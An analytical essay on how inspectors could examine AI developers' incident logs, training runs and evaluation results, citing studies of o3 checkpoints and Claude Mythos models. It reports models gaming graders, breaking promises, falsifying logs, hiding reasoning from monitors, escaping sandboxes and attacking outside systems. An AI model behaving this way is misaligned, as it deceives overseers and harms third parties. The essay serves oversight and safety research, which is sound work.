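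Anthropic's figures make random sampling look even less attractive. Six of the 141,006 runs were bad, so an inspector who picked 1,000 at random would have had about a 4 per cent chance of seeing at least one of them. For a 95 per cent chance, the inspector would have needed to pick about 55,000, nearly 40 per cent of the total.

Reading the log takes far less work than sampling transcripts at random, but the log contains only problems the company has already caught. Suppose a million transcripts contain 100 problems and the monitors catch 80. An inspector can read all 80 entries in a few days and learn a lot about them. The other 20 problems occur in about one in 50,000 of the remaining transcripts, so the inspector would need to sample around 150,000 to be confident of finding even one. As monitoring improves, random sampling becomes less likely to find anything new.

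It therefore makes more sense to sample where problems are likely or monitoring is weak. Every run of a badly configured test has the same fault, so one run from each test would be much more informative than thousands chosen at random. Four of the six bad runs came from a single exercise. Better still, the inspector could have someone check whether each supposedly sealed test environment could reach the internet, which would require almost no reading. Anthropic acknowledges that careful checks of this kind before the tests would have helped.

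Random samples are still useful for checking whether the company describes its monitoring accurately, and they may turn up a kind of problem nobody thought to search for. An outsider who receives only a summary cannot take such samples. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's written report on its risks. Anthropic had the right to veto the review, though it redacted nothing. Reviewers in that position can find weak arguments but are unlikely to find an event the company missed. For its separate investigation of the break-ins, METR negotiated wide access to transcripts and staff.

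### Whether people would still write things down

If staff know that an inspector will read their incident records, they may write less. Lawyers might advise them to discuss awkward events by phone, to call a near miss an "observation", or to delete logs as soon as the law allows. The inspector would then see a worse record than the one the company kept before inspections began. This is the main objection to opening near-miss records to inspectors. It is serious because most near misses harm nobody, so nobody outside the company will complain if they go unrecorded.

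Companies already have reasons to keep quiet. Anthropic voluntarily disclosed the false tip and received national headlines and a rebuke from the police. Bot Mutiny cites a report in The Verge that Google's Gemini model got into the websites of three real companies during a test in May, and that Google didn't disclose this until the Wall Street Journal approached it.

Regulators can respond by promising not to punish people who report promptly. Aviation has the longest experience of this. In 1974 an airliner crashed into a mountain on its way to Dulles airport near Washington, killing 92 people. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. That airline warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach pilots at other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration, which licenses pilots, set up a reporting scheme the next year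 and handed it in 1976 to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. A pilot who reports within ten days generally avoids a fine or a suspended licence, as long as the mistake was unintentional and involved no crime or accident. NASA has received more than two million reports, and it removes the names before sharing them.

In 2001, Denmark gave air traffic controllers who reported incidents confidentiality and protection from punishment, and made it an offence not to report. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900. Flying can't have become 60 times more dangerous in a year, so most incidents must previously have gone unreported. Because Denmark introduced the protection and the duty to report together, the increase doesn't show which mattered more.

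These schemes both support and answer the candour objection. The American one works partly because the regulator doesn't see who filed a report, whereas an inspector inside a developer could often guess. It might help if staff could report confidentially to a separate body, which would give inspectors the facts without the names. But protection must have limits, and a developer that repeatedly ignores the same fault should still face a penalty, even if it reports the fault promptly each time.

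Banking regulation relies more on a duty to keep records. International rules require large banks to keep ten years of data on operational losses, such as those from fraud, mistakes and computer failures. The data must cover losses of €20,000 or more and include the dates when each event occurred and when the bank discovered it. An inspector would need both dates to work out how long detection took.

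The banking rules also show how to discourage honest records. Under the standard formula, a large bank multiplies its capital requirement for operational risk by

ln(e − 1 + (LC/BIC)^0.8)

where LC is 15 times its average annual losses and BIC is a baseline that depends mainly on its income. When the two are equal, the multiplier is 1. If the bank leaves out half its losses, the multiplier falls to 0.83, which saves it 17 per cent of the capital. The European Union and the United Kingdom have fixed the multiplier at 1, so that banks there gain nothing on this count by omitting a loss. It's hard to know how many losses banks do omit, though the Italian inspections suggest that outside scrutiny can make records more honest.

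A bank's accounts can expose an unrecorded loss, but a near miss causes no financial loss for accounts to show. The closest substitute is the raw transcript, which software records automatically even when staff are reluctant to admit a mistake. Staff may soften a summary, but they would have to tamper with a transcript to do the same. Anthropic says it generally stores the transcripts of its benchmark tests. If it had deleted them after 90 days, it could not have found January's break-in in August. A duty to keep transcripts for a few years would therefore protect the most valuable evidence, even if staff became more guarded in what they wrote.

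Laws such as California's SB 53 require companies to report only fairly serious incidents, so inspectors would learn of most near misses from the company's own records or from voluntary reports. If protection for voluntary reports depended on filing within ten days of discovery, Anthropic's report to the police would have met the deadline, even though the tip was by then 81 days old. Such a deadline would not penalize a developer whose poor monitoring delayed discovery. Regulators could instead reserve the protection for developers whose monitors regularly pass a test with planted examples.

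## Training runs in progress: checkpoints from the training of OpenAI's o3

In its report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI acknowledged that cheating and unauthorised probing had increased during its models' training. The outside investigators could not follow this up because the terms of their visit excluded training. The best public evidence on what an inspector might find in a training run comes from o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research tested checkpoints from o3's training and published two studies of them, in March and July 2026.

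### What there is to see

The loss curve is the simplest record of a training run. During pretraining, the model gives a probability to each possible next token, and the loss measures how badly it predicted the tokens that actually came next:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(tᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens in the text, and p(tᵢ) is the probability the model assigned to token i based on the tokens before it. If the model gave every correct token a probability of one in eight, its loss would be ln 8, or about 2.08. The loss curve falls steeply at first and then more and more slowly. A sudden jump often means bad data or a hardware fault. The curve can show an inspector whether the run is going smoothly, but very little about how the model would behave.

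Reinforcement learning has a similar curve for the average reward. It rises both when the model gets better at its tasks and when it finds a way to fool the graders. An inspector would need more detailed records to tell which has happened.

| Record | What it contains | What an inspector might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints and tests run on them | Saved copies of the model, with scores and transcripts | How behaviour changed over the run |
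| Reinforcement learning environments | Tasks, tools and graders | Whether a task rewards cheating |
| Reward settings | What the grader can read and how it calculates the score | Whether the reward depends on something it shouldn't |
| Samples of attempts | Transcripts with their rewards | What the model did to earn its reward |
| Flagged episodes | Attempts that monitoring software marked as suspicious | Which problems staff knew about |
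| Log of changes and restarts | New data, repaired graders, returns to earlier checkpoints | What staff noticed and how they responded |

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes some of these records in use. Before training, Anthropic checked its environments for tasks that a model could cheat on, and fixed many but missed some. During training, monitoring software read the model's attempts. In a test on realistic examples of cheating, a key part of this software caught about 90 per cent of them often enough to raise a severe alarm. It did not reliably catch a model that stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it. An inspector who read only the flagged episodes would have the same difficulty as one who read only an incident log.

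The log of changes matters because developers keep adjusting a run. After Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview, they saw it taking permissions it should not have had and destroying things to get around obstacles, so Anthropic added training environments that penalised this. An inspector who compared checkpoints from before and after would see an improvement, but would need the log to know what caused it.

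Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) points out that a series of individually reasonable fixes can add up to a bad result. If staff see alarming passages in a model's chain of thought and repeatedly add examples of nicer-looking reasoning, they may teach the model to keep alarming thoughts out of its written reasoning. This could happen without anyone deciding to do it and without any single log entry looking wrong.

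### From 2 to 20 per cent

Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya published the March study, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, on OpenAI's alignment research blog. They studied a part of o3's reinforcement learning that was meant to make the model more capable and came before any safety training. They tested checkpoints in situations that give a model some reason to lie, cheat or hide its abilities. The share of attempts in which the model wrote that it was probably in an alignment test rose from about 2 per cent early on to 20.6 per cent by the end, although OpenAI had not trained it on tests of this kind.

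Training had probably made the model more inclined to think about tests. A better ability to recognise them doesn't seem to explain the rise, because when the researchers showed the model transcripts and asked which came from evaluations, its accuracy did not improve significantly over the same period. Longer reasoning doesn't seem to explain the rise either. In a test called Log Falsification, which pressures a model to hide readings that exceed a limit, the model wrote more and more often about how somebody might check its work, while the length of its reasoning barely changed.

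The researchers were more interested in a broader habit they call metagaming, which is reasoning about feedback or oversight that isn't part of the task's scenario. A model that obeys an instruction because a monitor might catch it disobeying is metagaming, whether or not it believes it is being tested. Metagaming also increased during capability tests, where the model never mentioned alignment tests.

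The increase depended heavily on the scenario. In one test, the researchers told the model that it was being evaluated and that scoring above a certain mark would block its deployment. It wrote about the evaluation much more as training progressed. When the researchers reversed the rule, so that scoring below the mark would block deployment, there was no significant increase. An inspector who received only an average across all tests could not have seen this difference.

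Successful cheating in the training environments stayed very rare throughout, so an inspector who tracked only that would have thought the run was healthy. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a LessWrong post, disputes the study's reading of the published transcripts.

### Whose wishes the model follows

A model may write about its grader without acting on it, or be influenced by the grader without ever mentioning it. The July study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), therefore measured behaviour. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what the model believes the grader rewards. This is hard to measure because graders usually reward what the developer wants, so a model that follows the grader usually behaves like one that follows the developer.

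The researchers tested whether a checkpoint followed the preferences of OpenAI's automatic grader or those of the company's leaders by changing what the model believed about them. They had an AI write thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, about an imaginary world. In one set, the grader preferred double quotation marks in computer code, while the leaders preferred single ones. Another set reversed these preferences. The researchers trained one copy of the checkpoint on each set and gave both copies the same programming tasks. If the copies used different quotation marks, the difference would show whose preference they followed.

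They measured the difference as

gap = ln(R₁ / (1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂ / (1 − R₂))

where R₁ is the share of attempts that use double quotation marks when the grader prefers them, and R₂ is the share when the grader prefers single ones. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The logarithms make it possible to compare habits that are nearly universal with habits that are rare.

The researchers repeated this for three aspects of coding style and for every pairing of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leaders and, as a control, EU law. They retrained 36 copies of each of four checkpoints, or 144 in all. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew from the early checkpoint to the late one, while the gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on short Python problems, but results were mixed on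 two of the other sets.

Højmark and colleagues then used the same method to study honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a particular tool, but it needed that tool to finish its task. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task no matter what, while OpenAI's leaders demanded honesty. The other copy learned that the grader rewarded honesty, while the leaders wanted the task finished no matter what.

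| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The documents made the late checkpoint honest when it believed that the grader would reward honesty. They did not make it dishonest, because it had broken its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before the researchers changed its beliefs. A second test, using Log Falsification, gave a similar pattern.

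The method has some experimental support. The researchers tried it on models they had deliberately trained to please one authority, and it usually identified the right one, though it had trouble with a model trained to please users. It also gave a strong result on a model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one set of tasks, that model shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

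But the evidence on o3 comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The researchers had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably. If an inspector used it on another company's model and found nothing, the model might be fine or the documents might have been poor.

An inspector could not have replaced this experiment by reading transcripts. On a different set of tests, Højmark and colleagues found that the early and late checkpoints wrote about graders at almost the same rate, in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts.

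### How a tendency could drop out of sight

OpenAI gave o3 safety training after the stage these studies cover. Suppose that by then the model had learned to do whatever its grader rewarded. The grader in safety training rewards honesty, so the model might come to value honesty, or it might merely learn that this grader rewards it. In the second case, it would behave well wherever it expected a grader and might behave differently elsewhere. Testers of the finished model would have trouble telling these outcomes apart, particularly if the model had also stopped writing about graders.

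Apollo Research argues that a scheming model would escape detection only if it chose its moments well and its reasoning was too obscure for people to predict its actions. A model might develop a tendency to scheme before it met both conditions. An inspector who tested checkpoints might then catch the tendency while the model still chose its moments badly or reasoned in ways people could follow.

The evidence from o3 is consistent with this but does not establish it. OpenAI's March study compared the late checkpoint with the finished model on three tests. In Log Falsification, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent of attempts and misbehaviour from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. The model may have become honest, or it may have learned not to write its metagaming down, and the researchers said they were still working on ways to tell which. In the second test, which gave the model an impossible programming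 task, metagaming barely changed. In the third, where a high score would block deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5 to 54.5 per cent and misbehaviour from 1.7 to 10.8 per cent. An inspector looking for that tendency would have done better to test the finished model than the checkpoint.

An earlier joint study by Apollo Research and OpenAI found that the finished o3 wrote about being evaluated in 2.3 per cent of samples. That is close to the rate at the start of the training run, though the two figures may not be strictly comparable. Someone who tested only the finished model could easily have concluded that little had changed during training.

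There is better evidence that models can respond to a grader without mentioning it. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's work on Claude Opus 4.8, in which software that reads the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, including some where the model had written nothing about grading. The o3 studies therefore give good evidence that reward-seeking rose during one training run, but weak evidence that it persisted, hidden, in the released model. Apollo says it is very uncertain about its view that scheming is easier to detect during training.

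### When the reward code could read the reasoning

Anthropic tries to keep the chain of thought away from the code that calculates rewards, so that training gives the model no incentive to censor it.

In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that this had failed in about 8 per cent of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes because of what it called a technical error. The error was in three groups of environments, which covered operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. It had also affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

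Anthropic doesn't know how much difference the error made. In one test, a model has to complete a secret task without a monitor detecting it. On transcripts with long chains of thought, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8 per cent of the time, while earlier models almost never did. The error may have contributed, but Mythos Preview was also much more capable generally. Comparing it with Opus 4.6 wouldn't show how much the error contributed, because Opus 4.6 had the same error.

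An outsider testing the finished model would have been very unlikely to discover the error. Users see automatic summaries of the reasoning, and even someone who read the full text could not tell whether Anthropic's training had caused the model to leave out a thought.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* estimates that finding the error in the training records would have taken one person a few hours. Redwood suggests reading 100 random samples of exactly what the reward code received. If 8 per cent of episodes have the fault, there is about a 99.98 per cent chance that at least one of the 100 will have it.

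The reader would also have to know that the chain of thought should not be there. Redwood suspects that poor communication inside Anthropic may have contributed to the problem.

A similar sample would probably have missed an earlier fault in Opus 4.6's training. The fault affected fewer than one in 10,000 episodes, so 100 samples would have had at most a 1 per cent chance of including one. The affected episodes were concentrated near the end of training, so an inspector could improve the odds by sampling that stage more heavily. Redwood Research also describes a test that doesn't require anyone to read the attempts. Software changes only the chain of thought in an old attempt and recalculates the reward. If the reward changes by more than its usual random variation, the reward code must be using the chain of thought.

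This is an unusually convenient problem for an inspector, because nobody has to interpret the model's motives to find it.

### Early warning against secrecy

One argument for standing access is that some problems are much harder to find later. After testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its June 2026 release, METR (2026) warned that further training might only make such models better at evading monitoring, and that a traditional pre-release evaluation could not rule this out. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a similar point about the Hugging Face attack, whose origins lay long before the final checkpoint.

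Access to checkpoints can also place a fairly small burden on the developer, which saves them anyway, and an inspector can test one while training continues. A pre-release test needs a nearly finished model, so time spent on it can delay the release. Apollo hopes to carry out training-run assessments itself, so it has an interest in making the burden sound small. Still, the o3 studies partly support the claim. Measuring stated awareness required only running tests and searching the transcripts, though measuring reward-seeking took much more work.

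The secrecy objection is serious because training methods are among a developer's most valuable possessions. Some of the information is valuable only in bulk. A competitor could train its own model on a large collection of chains of thought but would gain little from a handful. The developer can protect bulk material by keeping it on its own computers and limiting how much an inspector may copy. Other secrets, such as an improvement to a training algorithm, may fit in two sentences, and no network control can stop an inspector from remembering them.

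For secrets of that kind, Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting the people who come in, keeping them away from unrelated work and requiring a waiting period before they join a competitor. US law also makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets they learn through their work. These measures lower the risk but cannot remove it, and the developer might never prove where a leak came from.

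The records most useful to an inspector also tend to reveal the most intellectual property. To make sense of a sample of attempts, an inspector may need to know how the training algorithm compares them and what it does with bad ones. Anthropic removed parts of its discussion of training environments from the public version to protect intellectual property, though it gave its internal reviewers the full text and said some outside reviewers would get it too.

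Even an inspector with full access would have trouble interpreting o3's reasoning. The model repeatedly used ordinary words in odd ways, with "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" increasingly referring to whatever might be judging its work. The researchers found these terms only after a lot of manual review, and a search for "grader" or "test" would have missed many relevant passages. When the model misbehaved, they often could not tell why from its chain of thought. Apollo also acknowledges that nobody knows how much adjustment in response to warning signs is too much, so even an inspector with a complete log of changes would have no accepted standard for judging them.

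### Three narrower kinds of access

An inspector could examine a random sample of environments, including their graders and a few scored attempts from each. If 8 per cent of the environments had a fault, a sample of 30 would have about a 92 per cent chance of including at least one faulty environment. The inspector should draw the sample from a complete list and include some of each type of task, since faults can cluster, as Anthropic's did. A small sample would disclose much less about the company's other methods than full access would, but it could miss a pressure that is weak in any one environment and strong across hundreds. Apollo Research suggests looking for such a pressure by finding two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently and examining only the training data used between them.

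Inspectors could also write tests for the developer to run on each checkpoint, and the developer would send back the full transcripts. The July study was close to this arrangement, as OpenAI's side did most of the training. The developer keeps control of the model but also sees the tests, so its staff could keep adjusting the training until the scores improved, without ever training on the tests directly. Inspectors could guard against this by holding some tests back, and could rerun a few on site to check that the developer had used the right checkpoint. Following up a surprising answer would still be slower than with direct access.

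A third possibility is for the developer to report milestones. The UK AI Security Institute suggests testing a model when it passes the previous best on general benchmarks, including during training. These reports would reveal almost nothing about methods. An inspector could use them to decide when to look, but might miss a change in honesty that didn't coincide with a jump in ability.

| Type of access | o3's stated awareness of tests | o3's reward-seeking | Anthropic's reward error |
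|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled environments | Unlikely to reveal it | Might reveal a cause | Very likely to reveal it |
| Inspectors' tests run by the developer | Would reveal it | Would reveal it if the developer retrained copies | Unlikely to reveal it |
| Reported milestones | Might prompt a test | Might prompt a test | Would not reveal it |

Sampling and developer-run tests together would have covered all three problems without giving an inspector unrestricted access to the training system. They would be less useful for determining whether anything in training rewarded a model for undermining its developer's controls, the first question listed in Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026). Ruling that out would require seeing the whole training run. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) includes this question among those Apollo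 staff will study at OpenAI.

### Counting operations and measuring perplexity

Governments could instead ask for a number. In October 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told companies to report to the federal government if they were training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. They also had to report how they protected the model's weights and how it had performed in safety tests. A common approximation for the computing used in pretraining is

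operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

so a model with a trillion parameters (another name for weights) and 20 trillion tokens of text would need about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly. It had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

A count of the operations used in a training run reveals little about the developer's methods, and an inspector can compare it with the developer's supply of chips. It can also alert the inspector to a large run they didn't know about. But the count for o3 would have been the same whether or not the model had become more reward-seeking.

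Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. It is the exponential of the loss, so a model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. In November 2026, OpenAI published figures for its models' perplexity over time. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called this an excellent sign in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they suggested using perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

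Developers already calculate the loss throughout pretraining, so reporting perplexity would take little extra work. A fair comparison would require testing every model on the same text, which none of them had seen in training, and adjusting for differences in how they divide text into tokens.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with others on the problem, but he objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. Reinforcement learning can make a model far better at programming without making it better at predicting ordinary text. He also thought developers could easily game the measure, for instance by letting a model get worse at predicting the chosen text while it kept its useful skills.

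Kaplan's other objection was that a limit on perplexity would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, since they could use it to improve a model without reaching the limit. The o3 studies make this more worrying, because the checkpoints became more reward-seeking during reinforcement learning. These objections are weaker if developers report perplexity but face no limit on it. They would then have less reason to manipulate the figure, and an inspector could treat a sharp improvement as a reason to test the latest checkpoint.

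## Internal evaluation results: the tests of Claude Mythos 5.2

The o3 researchers tested checkpoints from the middle of training. Developers also test a model when it is finished or nearly finished, and publish a summary of the results, usually called a system card, when they release it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. They are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology.

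Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe behaviour by Mythos 5.2 in high-stakes settings as "low". One of the most encouraging results came from tests in a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) that Anthropic had deliberately weakened. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5, released in June, and 3.3 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5.

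### How a test becomes a number

The sandbox test measures what a model tends to do rather than what it can do, so testers leave a way out and see whether the model takes it. A model may have little reason to leave if it can finish its work inside, so a test made up of easy tasks could produce a low escape rate for almost any model. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so partly because many of their tasks were impossible.

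In a test of ability, testers also have to draw out the model's best performance. They may give it better tools, let it think for longer or remove the training that makes it refuse. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had teams of experts use the model on difficult biology problems. The teams reported significant operational trouble, and Anthropic said the model's ability was not necessarily to blame, according to passages quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The same model might have scored higher with fewer software problems.

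Models don't give the same answer every time, so the number of runs matters too. *Section 4a*, an outside summary of the system card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, describes an audit of about 2,300 sessions in roughly 1,150 scenarios, or about two sessions per scenario. If a model misbehaves in one scenario 10 per cent of the time, two sessions have only a 19 per cent chance of showing it. An audit of that size can estimate the average rate of misbehaviour well but easily miss a problem that occurs in only one scenario.

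The fall from 39 to 3.1 per cent is too large to be due to chance unless Anthropic ran very few scenarios. But testers would need about 60,000 independent scenarios for each model before the difference between 3.1 and 3.3 per cent met the usual standard of statistical significance.

A person or, often, another AI model then grades the transcripts, and the published description of the grading can be wrong. In June, Anthropic corrected the Mythos 5 system card because it described a grading change that staff had not yet made when they ran the published tests. The error concerned one benchmark, and Anthropic fixed it openly. An inspector with the grading code could have found the error, which no reader could have detected from the original card alone.

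Exclusions can change a result even more. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked models to try to get out of a simulated sandbox. A version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off succeeded without triggering an alert in 45 per cent of the attempts it made, according to the Chinese news report 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). AISI left out the runs in which the model refused to try, which were 64 per cent of the total. If the refusals count as failures, the rate is about 16 per cent:

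(1 − 0.64) × 0.45 ≈ 0.16

AISI had a good reason to exclude refusals, since it wanted to know what the model could do. The lower figure would be more relevant to how often the model both tries and succeeds when told to do something. An inspector needs enough detail to calculate either figure.

### From scores to "low"

No formula turns these numbers into a risk rating. In June Anthropic rated the alignment risk of Mythos 5 as "very low". It raised the rating to "low" for Mythos 5.1 and kept it there for Mythos 5.2. Mythos 5.2 therefore has a slightly worse rating than Mythos 5, although it did about twelve times better in the sandbox test.

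A rating depends on the test scores, how far the company trusts its tests, and how much damage the model could do. In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic explained that it had become less certain after the summer's incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model so far and also as probably the one with the greatest alignment-related risk, because a more capable model can do more harm on the rare occasions when it misbehaves.

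Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out the reasoning as a chain of claims. One is that severe, general, undetected misalignment is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this with four arguments, about its earlier models, its experience with deliberately bad training, the training of the models covered, and its alignment tests. Other claims concern whether safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned.

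In a simple model, the overall risk is the chance that the model has a dangerous tendency multiplied by the chance that safeguards then fail. If these are 2 per cent and 40 per cent, the risk is 0.8 per cent. If assessors come to trust the tests less and raise the first figure to 6 per cent, the risk triples to 2.4 per cent, even though the test scores are the same. An inspector should therefore ask which claims depend on the tests and how much the risk rating would change if the tests were worthless.

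Mowshowitz tentatively agrees that misalignment risk is still low, but complains that marginal ratings are based on "vibes". He says it is unclear what biology result would have crossed Anthropic's next threshold. He also rejects Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed a threshold for autonomy, citing METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to three. If Anthropic had written down beforehand what result would cross each threshold, an inspector could check its decision against that instead of only offering another opinion.

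### When the model suspects a test

Compared with other recent Claude models, Mythos 5.2 more often said that it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. AISI found that a pre-release version considered whether it was in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases.

Anthropic also looked for awareness that the model didn't put into words. It used tools that read the model's internal activity, and another model scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. The figures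 of 43 and 96 per cent are compatible because they come from different tests, and considering a possibility is much more common than acting on it.

Suspicion weakens a good score because the model may behave differently without it. Let a be the share of test runs in which the model suspects a test, m₁ its rate of misbehaviour in those runs, and m₂ its rate in the others. The published rate is

m = a × m₁ + (1 − a) × m₂

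In the worst case, the model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, so m₁ is zero. With a published rate of 3.1 per cent, m₂ would be about 5.4 per cent if the model suspects a test in 43 per cent of runs, not much worse than the published rate. If it suspects a test in 96 per cent of runs, m₂ would be about 78 per cent.

There is no evidence that Mythos 5.2 misbehaves anywhere near that often in real use. The calculation combines figures from different tests, and an honest model may also wonder whether a strange situation is a test. Anthropic's guidance allows Claude to say so when it suspects a test, and asks it to behave the same way regardless. The important question is whether it does, and cheema mainly complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness of being tested changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

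Earlier evidence was fairly reassuring. Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reported that evaluation awareness had risen significantly but still had only modest effects on behaviour. Anthropic and AISI have since disagreed about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 when researchers studied AISI's July incident. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) gives the two explanations as better training and awareness of being tested. These would lead to opposite conclusions about how the models behave in real use, and the improved scores alone aren't enough to tell which is right.

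Bad behaviour in a test is still good evidence of a problem even if the model writes that everything is simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure. An inspector should give less weight to good behaviour by a model that suspects it is in a simulation, but should not excuse its bad behaviour.

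To measure how suspicion of being tested affects the model's behavior, testers could write two versions of each scenario, one with the usual signs of a test and one with as few as possible, and run both many times. If the model is less suspicious in the more realistic version and misbehaves more, the original score understated its misbehavior. Comparing runs of an ordinary test where the model was suspicious with runs where it wasn't would take less work but be less reliable, because the scenarios that look most artificial may also be the ones that offer the least temptation to misbehave.

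### Hacker-Opus

A model can also pass alignment tests without recognizing them as tests, because they don't contain the situation in which it would misbehave. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) deliberately created such a model at Anthropic, called Hacker-Opus. They trained a checkpoint of a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of the company's reinforcement learning environments that they knew a model could cheat.

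In simulations based on the summer's real incidents, Hacker-Opus carried out unauthorised attacks on outside systems, in one case after describing them as real. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward. The checkpoint from before this training never made an unauthorised attack. Hacker-Opus appeared aligned in tests that had no clear grader or no harmful way to score highly. The researchers say it is very hard to tell from Anthropic's normal behavioural evaluations that anything is wrong with it.

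Hacker-Opus doesn't seem to have been scheming. The researchers found no signs of self-preservation, research sabotage, or interest in reward beyond the task at hand. That makes it less frightening than a scheming model, but not much easier to catch with the usual tests.

The experiment weakens the argument that a model is well aligned because it did well on ordinary tests, but it is not evidence that Mythos 5.2 has the same problem. The researchers deliberately chose flawed environments, and consider the resulting model a plausible stand-in for what might happen if a developer had not put serious effort into preventing cheating. Simulations in which the model had a grader to please readily revealed the problem. An inspector, especially one who had also sampled the training environments, would therefore want to know whether Anthropic ran the same simulations on Mythos 5.2, and could ask for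 the transcripts.

### What the summary leaves out

Raw transcripts are the most obvious thing to request. If a test of 1,000 scenarios produced 31 violations, an inspector could read all 31 transcripts in a few days and see whether the model had opened a stray file or used somebody's password. The inspector should also read some of the 969 passes, since the grader may have missed violations.

Transcripts may become less informative, though, because a clean chain of thought is weaker evidence if the model could have done the relevant thinking without writing it down. AISI estimated that GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, can solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the best model it had tested before. AISI's technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and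 colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than expected.

An inspector also needs a list of every run, including those the developer discarded or repeated. Suppose a model misbehaves 10 per cent of the time and a developer runs the same 100-scenario test five times. The lowest of the five results will be about 6.5 per cent on average, so the developer could make the model look a third safer by publishing only that result, without falsifying anything. Many runs are discarded for innocent reasons, such as a crashed server or a broken tool, so the list should give the reason for each and show whether the developer recorded it before seeing the score.

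Short testing time can also explain a clean result. Apollo Research and AISI each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). With 20 working days or more, testers can design new tests for the specific model and fix tests that don't work. An inspector would want to know when each team received the model, when it had to report, which tests it dropped for lack of time, and whether the developer changed the model afterwards.

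Staff dissent is harder to collect. A rating of "low" could reflect complete agreement or a meeting in which a third of the testers argued for a higher rating. Anthropic's August report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. An inspector would also want written views from the people who ran the tests, preferably from before they learned the final rating. Some would be reluctant to disagree in writing, so the inspector should be able to interview them privately.

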